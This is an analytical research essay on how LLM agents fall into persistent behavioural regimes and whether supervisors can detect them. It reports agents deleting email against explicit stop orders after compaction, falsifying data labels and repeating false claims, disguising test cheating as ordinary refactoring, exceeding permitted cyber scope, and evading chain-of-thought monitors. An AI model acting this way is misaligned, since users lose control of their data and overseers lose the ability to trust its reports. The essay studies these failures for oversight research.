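Training can also give a model a pattern of behaviour that nobody specified. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They asked each model 44 questions. When asked for ideas for making money quickly, a model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

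Wang and colleagues' explanation supports the idea of regimes. They suggest that models learn many characters from their original training text, and that narrow training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. The misbehaviour then spreads because those characters also do other bad things. The team used software that breaks a model's activations down into millions of separate features, and looked for the ones that had become more active after the bad training. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering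 with a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

The three tests are less favourable to this view. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. But the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the models still scored zero for misbehaviour. So the models were changing gradually inside before their behaviour visibly changed.

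In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that in most cases, broad misbehaviour increased steadily during training as the model got better at reproducing the bad examples. They also varied the training schedule to look for a solution in which the model learned the narrow task without misbehaving so widely, but did not find one. The misbehaviour also varied between questions, with one model's average harmlessness score ranging from 73 to 99 within a single set. A model that had switched as a whole from one regime to another would presumably be more consistent.

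The amount of spread can also vary. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measures it by how often the model's answers match the trained persona on subjects outside the training data. An unsafe persona spread more when training changed only the model's earlier layers, while the choice of layers made little difference for a flattering persona.

The misalignment was easy to reverse, which is the opposite of what hysteresis would predict. Wang and colleagues took the model that had trained on 6,000 insecure code examples and trained it on 120 secure ones, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on good health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. The reversal was not quite complete. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original levels, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the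 one retrained on secure code.

All of these regimes are in the model's parameters, so a supervisor would see them as a different product rather than a change of mode during a task.

### Behaviour tied to a cue

Training can also tie a pattern of behaviour to a cue in the context, so a model's behaviour can change within a session. *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), discusses a study in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of annotation to its code only when somebody is testing it. The model learned from these descriptions alone to add the annotations when a prompt stated or implied that it was being tested.

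The researchers wrote the rule in that case, but not in another that *The Persona Selection Model* also describes. Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer like the good Terminator of the second film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model behaved like the evil one. This training included no examples of the evil behaviour, so the behaviour must have come from what the model had already learned about the films.

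This is the clearest case here of a regime nobody designed. The two characters differ in kind, and a single date is enough to switch the model from one to the other. The transition is defined, though only someone who knew the films could have guessed it. The essay gives no evidence that the evil character persists once the date has left the context, and it does not report how often the cue works.

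### How gradual evidence can give a sharp change

Marks and colleagues offer a general explanation for results like these, called the persona selection model. It holds that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training narrows these to versions of one character, the Assistant. The model still has a probability distribution over personas, which the context can shift. For instance, a long series of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests is strong evidence for a version that complies with everything.

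The arithmetic of evidence then makes sharp changes quite likely. Suppose only two personas are possible, a careful engineer and a careless one. At the start, the odds of the careless one are 1 to 999. Each message in the context is four times as likely to occur alongside the careless engineer as alongside the careful one. By Bayes' rule, each message multiplies the odds by four, so after $n$ messages the odds $o$ and the probability $p$ of the careless persona are

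$$o = \frac{4^n}{999}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}.$$

| Messages | Odds | Probability of the careless persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.064 | 6% |
| 5 | 1.03 | 51% |
| 7 | 16.4 | 94% |
| 9 | 262 | 99.6% |

Every message adds the same amount, $\log 4$, to the log odds. But the first three messages raise the probability by about 6 percentage points, and the next four raise it by 88. Someone who saw only the behaviour would notice almost no change, then a switch, then almost no change again.

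Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this kind of account on real models. They asked models whether a given statement was something they would say, and filled the context with up to 128 earlier questions answered as a particular persona would answer them, such as a narcissist. They also steered the models' activations towards or away from the persona. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona is

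$$\log o = b + am + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the starting value, $m$ is the strength of the steering, $a$ is its effect, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\gamma$ sets how much they count. The effects of steering and examples add up. In the example of the two engineers, steering with the same effect as two messages would move the even point from the fifth message to the third.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths not used to fit it. The researchers could also predict how many examples would make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for two other small models. The larger Llama 3.1 70B followed the same pattern but needed only a few examples.

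The exponent $1-\alpha$ is there because each new example adds less to the log-odds than the one before, which can make the switch much more gradual. If the two engineers' log-odds grew with the square root of the number of messages ($\alpha = 0.5$), the probability would reach 6% after 9 messages instead of 3, 51% after 25 instead of 5, and 94% after 49 instead of 7. The rise from 6% to 94% would take 40 messages instead of 4, which might give a supervisor time to notice.

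If this account is right, the gradual view and the regime view can both be true. The log-odds vary by degree, as a model's position on the Assistant Axis does, but the behaviour is usually near one extreme or the other. This would also explain why Wang and colleagues could detect a growing persona feature before any misbehaviour.

This account doesn't make regimes especially hard to reverse. After seven messages that favour the careless engineer, four that favour the careful one equally strongly bring the probability of the careless one back down to 6%, along the same curve it rose on. A longer history takes more messages to outweigh. After 15 messages favouring the careless engineer, it would take ten opposing ones to bring the odds back to about even. That inertia comes from the text, so deleting the messages would remove it. The model's own replies complicate this, because they also enter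 the context and count as evidence.

The account also leaves open what happens near the even point. At 51%, half of all runs might come from a thoroughly careless agent and half from a careful one, or every run might come from a somewhat careless agent. Marks and colleagues lean towards the first possibility, since they expect chance to affect which version of the Assistant appears in a given run. Bigelow and colleagues' results fit either, because they measured yes-or-no answers, which can't be half careless, and fitted their formula to averages. A better test could start an agent many times from the same context near the even point and measure something that varies by degree, such as the share of its edits that it tests. Two clusters in the results would indicate regimes, and a single cluster would indicate a blend.

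Assuming only two personas also makes a switch more likely. If there were a hurried engineer between the careful and careless ones, the evidence could favour that persona for a while, and the change would happen in smaller steps. With hundreds of intermediate personas, it might not look like a switch at all. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two-way concepts, and Marks and colleagues regard it as an open question how much of an assistant's behaviour personas explain.

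## Whether a regime persists or is rebuilt from the text

Unlike Degani's cruise control, which stored its mode in a memory cell, a language model has no memory cell for its way of working. If an agent keeps cutting corners after the user has lifted a deadline, the cause must be something that carries over between steps. This is mainly the context, along with any notes the agent keeps in files and the settings in the harness.

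Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, writes this arrangement as two rules. If $X_t$ is the context at step $t$ and $Y_t$ is the text the model produces, then

$$Y_t \sim P(\cdot \mid X_t), \qquad X_{t+1} = N(X_t, Y_t).$$

The model draws $Y_t$ at random, with probabilities that depend only on the context $X_t$. The software then applies an update rule $N$ to make the next context, for example by adding $Y_t$ to the end of $X_t$. The same context gives the same probabilities however it came about, so in this strict sense the model has no hysteresis.

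But the user doesn't control the whole context. Lifting the deadline adds one message and leaves the rushed edits in place, along with whatever the agent wrote about them. The agent may therefore keep rushing after the deadline is lifted, which for the user is effectively hysteresis.

If an agent rebuilds its regime from the text in its context, the regime should get stronger as the agent reads more of its own output, and disappear when the agent starts afresh without that text. It should also change when the harness shortens the context, even if nobody asked for a change.

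### How a run could commit itself

The example of the careful and careless engineers shows how the first of these could work. Suppose the evidence so far makes the two equally likely, and that the careless engineer writes a rushed reply 80% of the time and the careful one 20%. If the model treats its own replies as evidence, each rushed reply multiplies the odds of the careless engineer by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and each careful reply divides them by 4.

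| Rushed replies minus careful ones | Probability of the careless engineer | Chance that the next reply is rushed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 94% | 76% |
| 3 | 98% | 79% |

The average over many runs stays at 50%, because the first reply moves half of them to 80% and the other half to 20%. Each run, however, tends towards one end and stays there. A run at 94% has only a 6% chance of ending up careful. But only its replies keep it there, and deleting them would return it to 50%.

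Real agents may not weigh their own replies in this way. In Ding and colleagues' long coding sessions, drift did not build up over time, although the example predicts it would.

### Pushing a loop off course

Kaplanski tested how easily inserted text diverts a model that repeatedly continues its own output. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was told to continue a short seed text, then read the result and continued again, for 30 steps. In the main version, the software appended each output to the context and kept only the latest 12,000 characters. At step 15, it inserted a passage from late in a different run that looked as if it belonged there. The dose was the passage's length in tokens.

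To compare runs, Kaplanski converted the last 4,000 characters of each context into numbers that represent their meaning and grouped them into 12 clusters. A run counted as a switch if it ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same seed. It counted as a persistent escape only if it changed cluster at the injection and was still in that new cluster at the last step.

| Dose (tokens) | Switched | Persistent escape |
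|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51% | 7% |
| 200 | 62% | 13% |
| 400 | 67% | 16% |

Kaplanski estimates that about 40 tokens, or two sentences, are enough to make half of the runs switch. But two undisturbed runs with the same seed also ended in different clusters 35% of the time, purely through random sampling. Even the largest dose of text added only 32 percentage points to that baseline. Off-topic text had almost no effect on this loop.

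At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at the injection, but most did not stay in the new cluster. By the end, 32 were still there, 13 had gone back, and 24 had moved to another. A looser measure counts every run that left its original cluster and was still outside it at the end, which gives 56 of 200, or 28%. Kaplanski's summary gives about 36% for this measure, which doesn't fit these counts, since only 34.5% of the runs left their original cluster in the first place.

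When the software instead kept the whole history, the looser measure reached 50% at about 400 tokens and levelled off at 75% to 80%, and persistent escape first reached about half of the runs at 1,500 tokens (95% confidence interval 41% to 61%). Persistent escape fell to 32% at 2,000 tokens, but this dip mostly disappeared when Kaplanski let the runs continue for another 50 steps. By then, 46% to 53% of the runs at the three highest doses were in the cluster they had entered 64 steps earlier.

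Kaplanski says the loop returned to its old course because the shorter memory had dropped the injected text before the run ended. This is doubtful for doses up to 400 tokens. The context held about 10,000 characters at step 15, or roughly 670 per step, so a 12,000-character memory holds about the last 18 steps. The runs ended 14 steps after the injection, so all 400 tokens should still have been in memory. By then, the shorter memory had lost the opening of the text. The comparison shows that the update rule affects persistence, but not why.

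Kaplanski also tried loops in which each output replaces the context. Almost any injection seemed to cause a switch in these loops, but only because the injected text became the entire next context. When the model could read the injected text for one step but its own output became the next context, the switch rate fell to between 12% and 32%.

These experiments come close to showing that a regime persists. After 64 steps, the clusters reflected only the model's own recent writing, and about half of the runs were still in the cluster the injection had put them in. However, the injected text was still in the context, so either it or the model's later output could have kept them there. Deleting the injected text and keeping the later output would distinguish these explanations.

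The study also tested only two models, both small and from OpenAI, and neither had tools or a task. The clusters group texts by content and style, so they don't measure whether an agent works carefully. At 400 tokens, three clustering methods gave persistent escape rates of 10%, 16% and 39.5%.

In Lu and colleagues' regression, by contrast, the user's latest message mattered far more than the model's previous position. The two results are compatible, because a chat has a new user message at every turn and Kaplanski's loop had no user. A coding agent falls between them. It may take hundreds of steps without a new request, though tool results keep adding outside text. Its regimes probably last longest between user messages.

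### A transition that nobody commands

Compaction replaces most of the context in a single step, much as in Kaplanski's replacement loops. *Slipstream* (2026) notes that the harness often starts it well before the context is full. If the agent behaves differently afterwards, compaction is an indirect mode transition of the kind Leveson warned about. The harness could announce that compaction has occurred, since the software can detect when it runs. Announcing what has changed is harder. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect the errors in a summary from the compacted context alone.

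In the best-known case, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported on 23 February 2026 that OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, had started deleting her email. Simon Willison's weblog reproduces her account. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction".

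Her screenshots show that she ordered the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, while it kept running commands. One command contained the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If the latest message always outweighed the earlier text, her orders should have stopped the agent. But the harness may have held them until the current run finished, in which case the model never read them.

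Accounts of the damage differ. An AI-generated summary, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), refers to hundreds of deleted emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent attempted to delete emails. Fortune (2026) quotes a conference speaker who said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The explanation comes from Yue herself, who wasn't sure it was complete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

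### Removing a rule and putting it back

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this incident. They gave an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, an inbox and almost the same instruction. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletions.

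In 100 sessions, no agent deleted anything before compaction, but 30 did afterwards. The message to continue came only after compaction, so it could explain part of the increase. However, every session received that message, and whether the summary kept the instruction still made a large difference. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it was missing (37%).

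Repeating the instruction in the user's first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In the session that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the summary had recast the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, so the repeated instruction conflicted with the rest of the context. Some of the problem therefore remained after the user reversed the change that caused it. One would expect this user-side hysteresis if the regime is rebuilt from the text.

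Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, edited a summary directly. Each task had a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and ended with a request that would break it. With the full context, the model GLM-5.1 never broke the rule. With a summary that left the rule out, it broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero. In this case the behaviour followed the text in both directions and showed no hysteresis.

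Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. Each figure below is the share of 15 attempts in which the agent broke the rule.

| Author of the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe with its own summaries but broke the rule in about half of its attempts when it read another model's. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which agent read them, so Chen overstates the result in concluding that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure. Still, a supervisor who knew only which model was acting would have missed much of what determined its behaviour.

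### What a summary keeps

How often compaction removes a rule depends on the kind of rule and on the test. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long contexts and found that only 17% survived compaction on average. That average includes two methods that don't use a language model to summarize, and these kept almost nothing. GPT-5.4 mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. More instructions survived when the context was shorter (around 90% in one set of 10,000-token contexts) or when the instruction was near the end.

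*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found much better retention in 44 real coding sessions, where 81% of 269 user instructions survived the next compaction. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The agent can often recover a description of the product from its files, but a request to leave a folder alone may exist only in the conversation.

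Their controlled test used a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary had lost 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65. Each new summary drew on the previous one, and nothing restored a rule once it was lost. Some of the rise may reflect which runs lasted long enough to reach the later summaries, because the models differed so much in how many rules they dropped. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, although the harness had asked for constraints that should persist.

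Forcing compaction earlier or later barely changed the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The goal and the work so far were on disk, so the agent could recover them. A supervisor who judged the agent by its results might therefore not notice when a rule disappeared. Salle and colleagues did not show that the missing rules caused cheating, because the cheating in their runs began before the first compaction.

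*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents lose constraints when their context is rewritten, and that shortening the context without rewriting it is safer. It cites an experiment in which agents that replaced old tool results with placeholders solved as many problems as agents that summarised. But as Salle and colleagues point out, both kinds of agent kept the original task prompt, so neither could have lost the rules in it.

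A more direct remedy is to keep rules separate from the text being summarised. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect instructions from the user's messages and attach the list after each compaction. More than 90% of the instructions survived in each of their three main settings. Some harnesses already protect part of the context. The one in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt and the agent's latest step, and summarises the rest.

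An instruction can also weaken while it is still in the context. Researchers found in 2024 that models make poor use of information in the middle of long texts, and Chen cites a 2026 study by Gamage in which prohibitions weakened as conversations grew longer. Chen saw no such weakening in GLM-5.1, but tested it with an uncompacted context of only 5,900 tokens. Wang and colleagues' result is more reassuring because their agent did nothing wrong as its context grew to 100,000 tokens, but it had not yet been told to continue.

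### Which agents meet the condition

A regime can persist without a memory cell as long as something keeps supplying the text that produces it. How long the regime lasts depends on where that text comes from.

| What carries the pattern | After compaction | In a new session |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | Persists | Persists |
| A system message or protected rule | Persists if the harness keeps it | Persists if the harness loads it again |
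| A memory file | Persists if the agent reads it again | Persists if the agent reads it |
| The conversation, including the agent's own output | Persists as far as the summary preserves it | Gone |

Chen's results support the top two rows. Across seven models, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company rules that the models had no other reason to follow. It raised the rate by only 6 points for norms the models had already learned in training, such as refusing to disclose a customer's social security number. Compaction made no difference when Chen put company rules in a system message that the harness preserved.

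Memory files are less dependable than they look because agents condense their memories. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, condensing could keep a claim while dropping the limits on its use. A new session can therefore start with a record of a permission that nobody gave.

Most of the disputed regimes, such as cutting corners after a deadline, would belong in the bottom row. They are most likely to meet the persistence condition in an agent that works alone for many steps within a single context. A supervisor could lose track of such a regime, much as Degani forgot his cruise control. Regimes are less likely to meet the condition in a chat, where each user message can change the model's behavior, and the condition fails whenever a summary leaves out the text that sustained the regime.

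Even when a regime does persist, telling the agent to work carefully again does not reliably end it, because the instruction only adds a sentence to the text that made the agent careless. In Wang and colleagues' inbox test, agents still deleted email in 13 of every 100 sessions when the instruction was repeated. Starting a new session without the old conversation is more reliable, unless the careless habits have been carried over in the agent's files.

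## Whether a supervisor can be told which regime an agent is in

A cockpit display takes the autopilot's mode from the variable that sets it, so it can be wrong only if something has broken. A harness can display its permission mode in the same way. But no variable in an agent records that it has started to cut corners. An indicator for that regime would have to infer it from other evidence, such as the model's activations, its answers to questions, or the reasoning it writes before it acts, and that inference can be wrong even when nothing has broken.

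### What an indicator needs

An indicator of an agent's regime requires a clear definition of that regime. An agent that skips the tests after editing a code comment may be cutting corners or may just be sensible, and nobody can count the indicator's mistakes until someone decides how to classify such cases. The indicator must also turn on when the agent is in the regime and stay off otherwise, in ordinary use as well as in the laboratory.

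The indicator has to change before the agent acts, because an agent can delete a folder with one command, and an indicator that changes afterwards only records what happened. Finally, the person reading it has to understand it well enough to act. The A320's display window at Strasbourg arguably met the other requirements, since "-33" correctly showed the descent the crew had commanded and appeared before the crash. It failed this last requirement if the crew read the number as an angle.

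### Reading the activations

The best-developed way to read a trait from a model's activations uses persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth. Chen and colleagues (not the group that studied tool calls) introduced them in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait to extract its vector, so in principle someone could extract a "careless engineer" vector.

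Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built a working display on this method for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. For each of six traits, they had another model write 40 questions and five pairs of opposing system prompts. One prompt in a pair might tell Llama to be sycophantic and the other to be honest. Llama answered every question under every prompt, which gave 400 answers per trait, and a judge model removed those that didn't express what the prompt asked for. Like the Assistant Axis, the vector $v$ is a difference between two averages, here the activations for the sycophantic answers minus those for the honest ones. The score is then

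$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

where $a$ is the model's activations at the last token of the user's message. A score of 1 means that the activations extend along $v$ by its full length. The score is available before the model writes the first word of its answer, so it meets the requirement on timing.

To check the scores, the researchers generated system prompts that asked for each trait at levels from 1 to 10. The scores correlated closely with the requested levels, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.90 for all six traits. Because the levels came from the prompts and not from Llama's answers, this only shows that the score tracks which traits the model was told to show, which is easier than predicting what it will do. The scores also responded unevenly to conversation. In simulated chats with an ordinary assistant, messages designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by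 0.66, while messages designed to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06.

In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants misjudged how strongly their own system prompts would activate 11 of 15 traits, and tended to overestimate desirable traits and underestimate undesirable ones. Karny and colleagues tested a display of these activations on 246 people, who chatted with a bot for ten minutes and then rated its traits. Ratings from people who saw any display were closer to the activation scores than ratings from those who saw none, by about a third of a standard deviation. A display that updated after every message improved on a fixed one by a similar amount. People without a display became more confident in their ability to predict the bot, though their ratings were no better.

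However, the researchers marked the ratings against the same scores that the display showed. One participant ignored the display, read the bot's replies, and gave the bot the highest possible empathy rating. The empathy score had been negative on every turn, so Karny and colleagues count this as a large error, although they also say that the replies read as supportive. It could equally be an error in the score. The user study didn't compare the scores with an independent judgement of the replies, which would be needed to find out.

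A reading can also respond to changes it isn't meant to detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, with a different share of harmful ones for each copy. The internal reading for power-seeking rose steadily with that share, reaching 71% of its full shift when three-quarters of the answers were harmful. But training on correct answers alone also moved the reading, by about twice as much as the harmful answers added, without making the model's behaviour any less aligned. Kaplan calls the readings "sensitive but not specific", and a warning based on this one could be triggered by a harmless change.

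The same copies behaved differently depending on whether they reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, the copy trained on answers that were three-quarters harmful declined unneeded resources and influence 30 percentage points less often than the copy trained on correct answers. With reasoning on, the difference was about 1 point, too small to distinguish from noise. Allowing 256 tokens of reasoning was enough to remove most of the difference. Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning off, so they don't contradict the good behaviour with reasoning on, but a supervisor who relied on them would have expected bad behaviour that mostly didn't occur. The study compared differently trained versions of a model and didn't test whether internal readings could detect a change during a task.

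Developers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to recognise one kind of behaviour. Researchers usually grade probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that even a probe with an AUC of 0.998 may not have identified malicious content, since it may have learned a shortcut that works on the test data. Probes can also fail on data unlike their training data. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found that probes for deception and sycophancy carried over better to ten other datasets when they used only persona directions instead of all the activations.

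Examples of a rare regime may be hard to collect, but a probe may not need many. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), probes trained on one to ten positive examples generally worked better with many negative examples than with equal numbers of each, and probes on larger models needed fewer positives. The approach assumes that a misbehaving agent represents its state and goals coherently. That seems plausible for an agent that is lying, but one that has merely become careless may have no such representation.

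### Asking the agent

Asking the agent whether it is being careful would take much less work. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether such answers contain information specific to the model giving them. They measured how nine models from six labs behaved in nine sets of tests, running three of the models both with and without reasoning. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. They then compared several ways of predicting which situations would produce more of each behaviour.

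| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
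| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models' answers about themselves were no better than their answers about AI agents in general, and were more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description put their own rate 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for a generic agent. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give way to pushback on any subject, so a monitor relying on its answers would never have given a warning. Frontier models did not do detectably better than small ones, though the margin of error does not rule out a small improvement.

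Two questionnaire studies found that models' descriptions of themselves often don't match their behaviour. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits peculiar to language models, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The models' answers had an average correlation of 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour, though the correlation for wordiness was higher, at 0.40. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), all 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of a scale of impulsiveness, but most then behaved impulsively in scenarios based on the questionnaire's statements.

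These studies were about general tendencies, whereas a supervisor wants to know about the current task. An agent can reread its context and might notice that it stopped running the tests an hour ago. But Blandfort and Pawar also gave models a record of their own past behaviour, and a separate model that read the same record made better predictions (a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19). On that evidence, a supervisor would do better to give the log to another model than to ask the agent.

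An agent may also stick to a false account of what it has done. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task that Apollo Research gave it. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or did not correct them.

### Reading the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This reasoning looks like the most promising material for an indicator, because it is in ordinary language and comes before the action. A second model, called a monitor, can read it and alert a person. OpenAI already runs such a monitor on GPT-6 Astra, where it reads both the reasoning and the actions whenever the model uses tools.

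OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor with access only to the reasoning did worse on Astra for most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra writes less reasoning and sometimes almost none. A monitor with access to both the reasoning and the actions also generally did worse, but one with access only to the actions did better than it had on Sol.

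In a group of tests very close to the regime in question, OpenAI gave both models coding tasks that they could complete only by cheating. Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary code modularisation. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment. But the effect is similar for a supervisor, who has little reason to stop an agent that describes its shortcuts as good practice.

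Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. When told to follow a rule, such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded 60.9% of the time in reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly.

Even candid reasoning may not reveal what an agent will do next. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where it could attack targets outside the permitted scope. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to provoke this, Astra considered the scope in its reasoning every time but still often exceeded it. Kaplan found a similar mismatch between reasoning and replies in the copy of Qwen trained entirely on harmful advice. Of 335 replies to questions about self-interest, about 52 were misaligned,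 and 22 of those followed reasoning that a classifier had judged aligned. Kaplan treats this check as exploratory because nobody had validated the classifier on reasoning.

There are good reasons not to dismiss this source. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so if a task needs long reasoning, some of it should still be visible. Astra almost never evaded a monitor that was built for a particular test and could see everything it wrote and did, though OpenAI designed that monitor to miss little, with less concern for false alarms. But a careless agent isn't trying to hide anything, and it probably won't reason at length before skipping a check. The more relevant problem is therefore the short, bland reasoning that OpenAI found without any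 instruction to evade.

### An agent that thinks it is being tested

An indicator's developers can measure its accuracy only on cases where they know the right answer, and most of those cases are tests. If an agent behaves differently when it recognises that it is being evaluated, which is called evaluation awareness, the indicator's test results may not apply to ordinary work.

Models have some information about whether they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Astra also writes about being tested more often than earlier models did. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with simulated tools, it found signs of evaluation awareness in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate in the original, real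 sessions, which involved several models, was 0.76%. In Apollo's tests, Astra's rate was 41.1% at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

These figures count only what the models wrote down. A model that writes less reasoning can recognise a test without mentioning it, and any indicator based on written reasoning has this weakness.

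It isn't clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, or in which direction. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. It may have attacked some targets for that reason, even though one would expect a model to behave better when it thinks somebody is watching, but the institute doesn't yet know. Kaplan found little sign of any effect. When Qwen's context contained 100 harmful medical answers, on 75% of questions it mentioned being tested, but its behaviour did not shift. The questions that looked most like tests also produced neither more nor less drift than the others. When OpenAI excluded the replayed tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

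An agent's belief that it is being tested could count as a regime by the standards of the previous sections, since cues in the context trigger it and it may last as long as they remain. An indicator of this belief would be awkward to build, because developers could check it only by running tests.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that somebody solves all of this and builds a detector for corner-cutting that catches 90% of cases and wrongly lights on only 5% of normal steps. Suppose also that agents cut corners in 1% of their steps. In 10,000 steps, there are 100 bad ones, and the detector catches 90. There are 9,900 normal ones, and it lights on 495 of them. So of 585 alarms, 90 are right:

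$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 15\%.$$

The detector catches about 90% of cases and raises false alarms on a few of every hundred normal steps, but the regime is so rare that false alarms outnumber correct detections. Lowering the false alarm rate would help far more than catching the remaining 10% of cases.

| Normal steps that set off the lamp | Alarms in 10,000 steps | Share of alarms that are right |
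|---|---|---|
| 5% | 585 | 15% |
| 1% | 189 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90% |

AUC doesn't depend on how rare the positive cases are, so when they are rare, an indicator can have an excellent AUC even if most of its positive signals are wrong.

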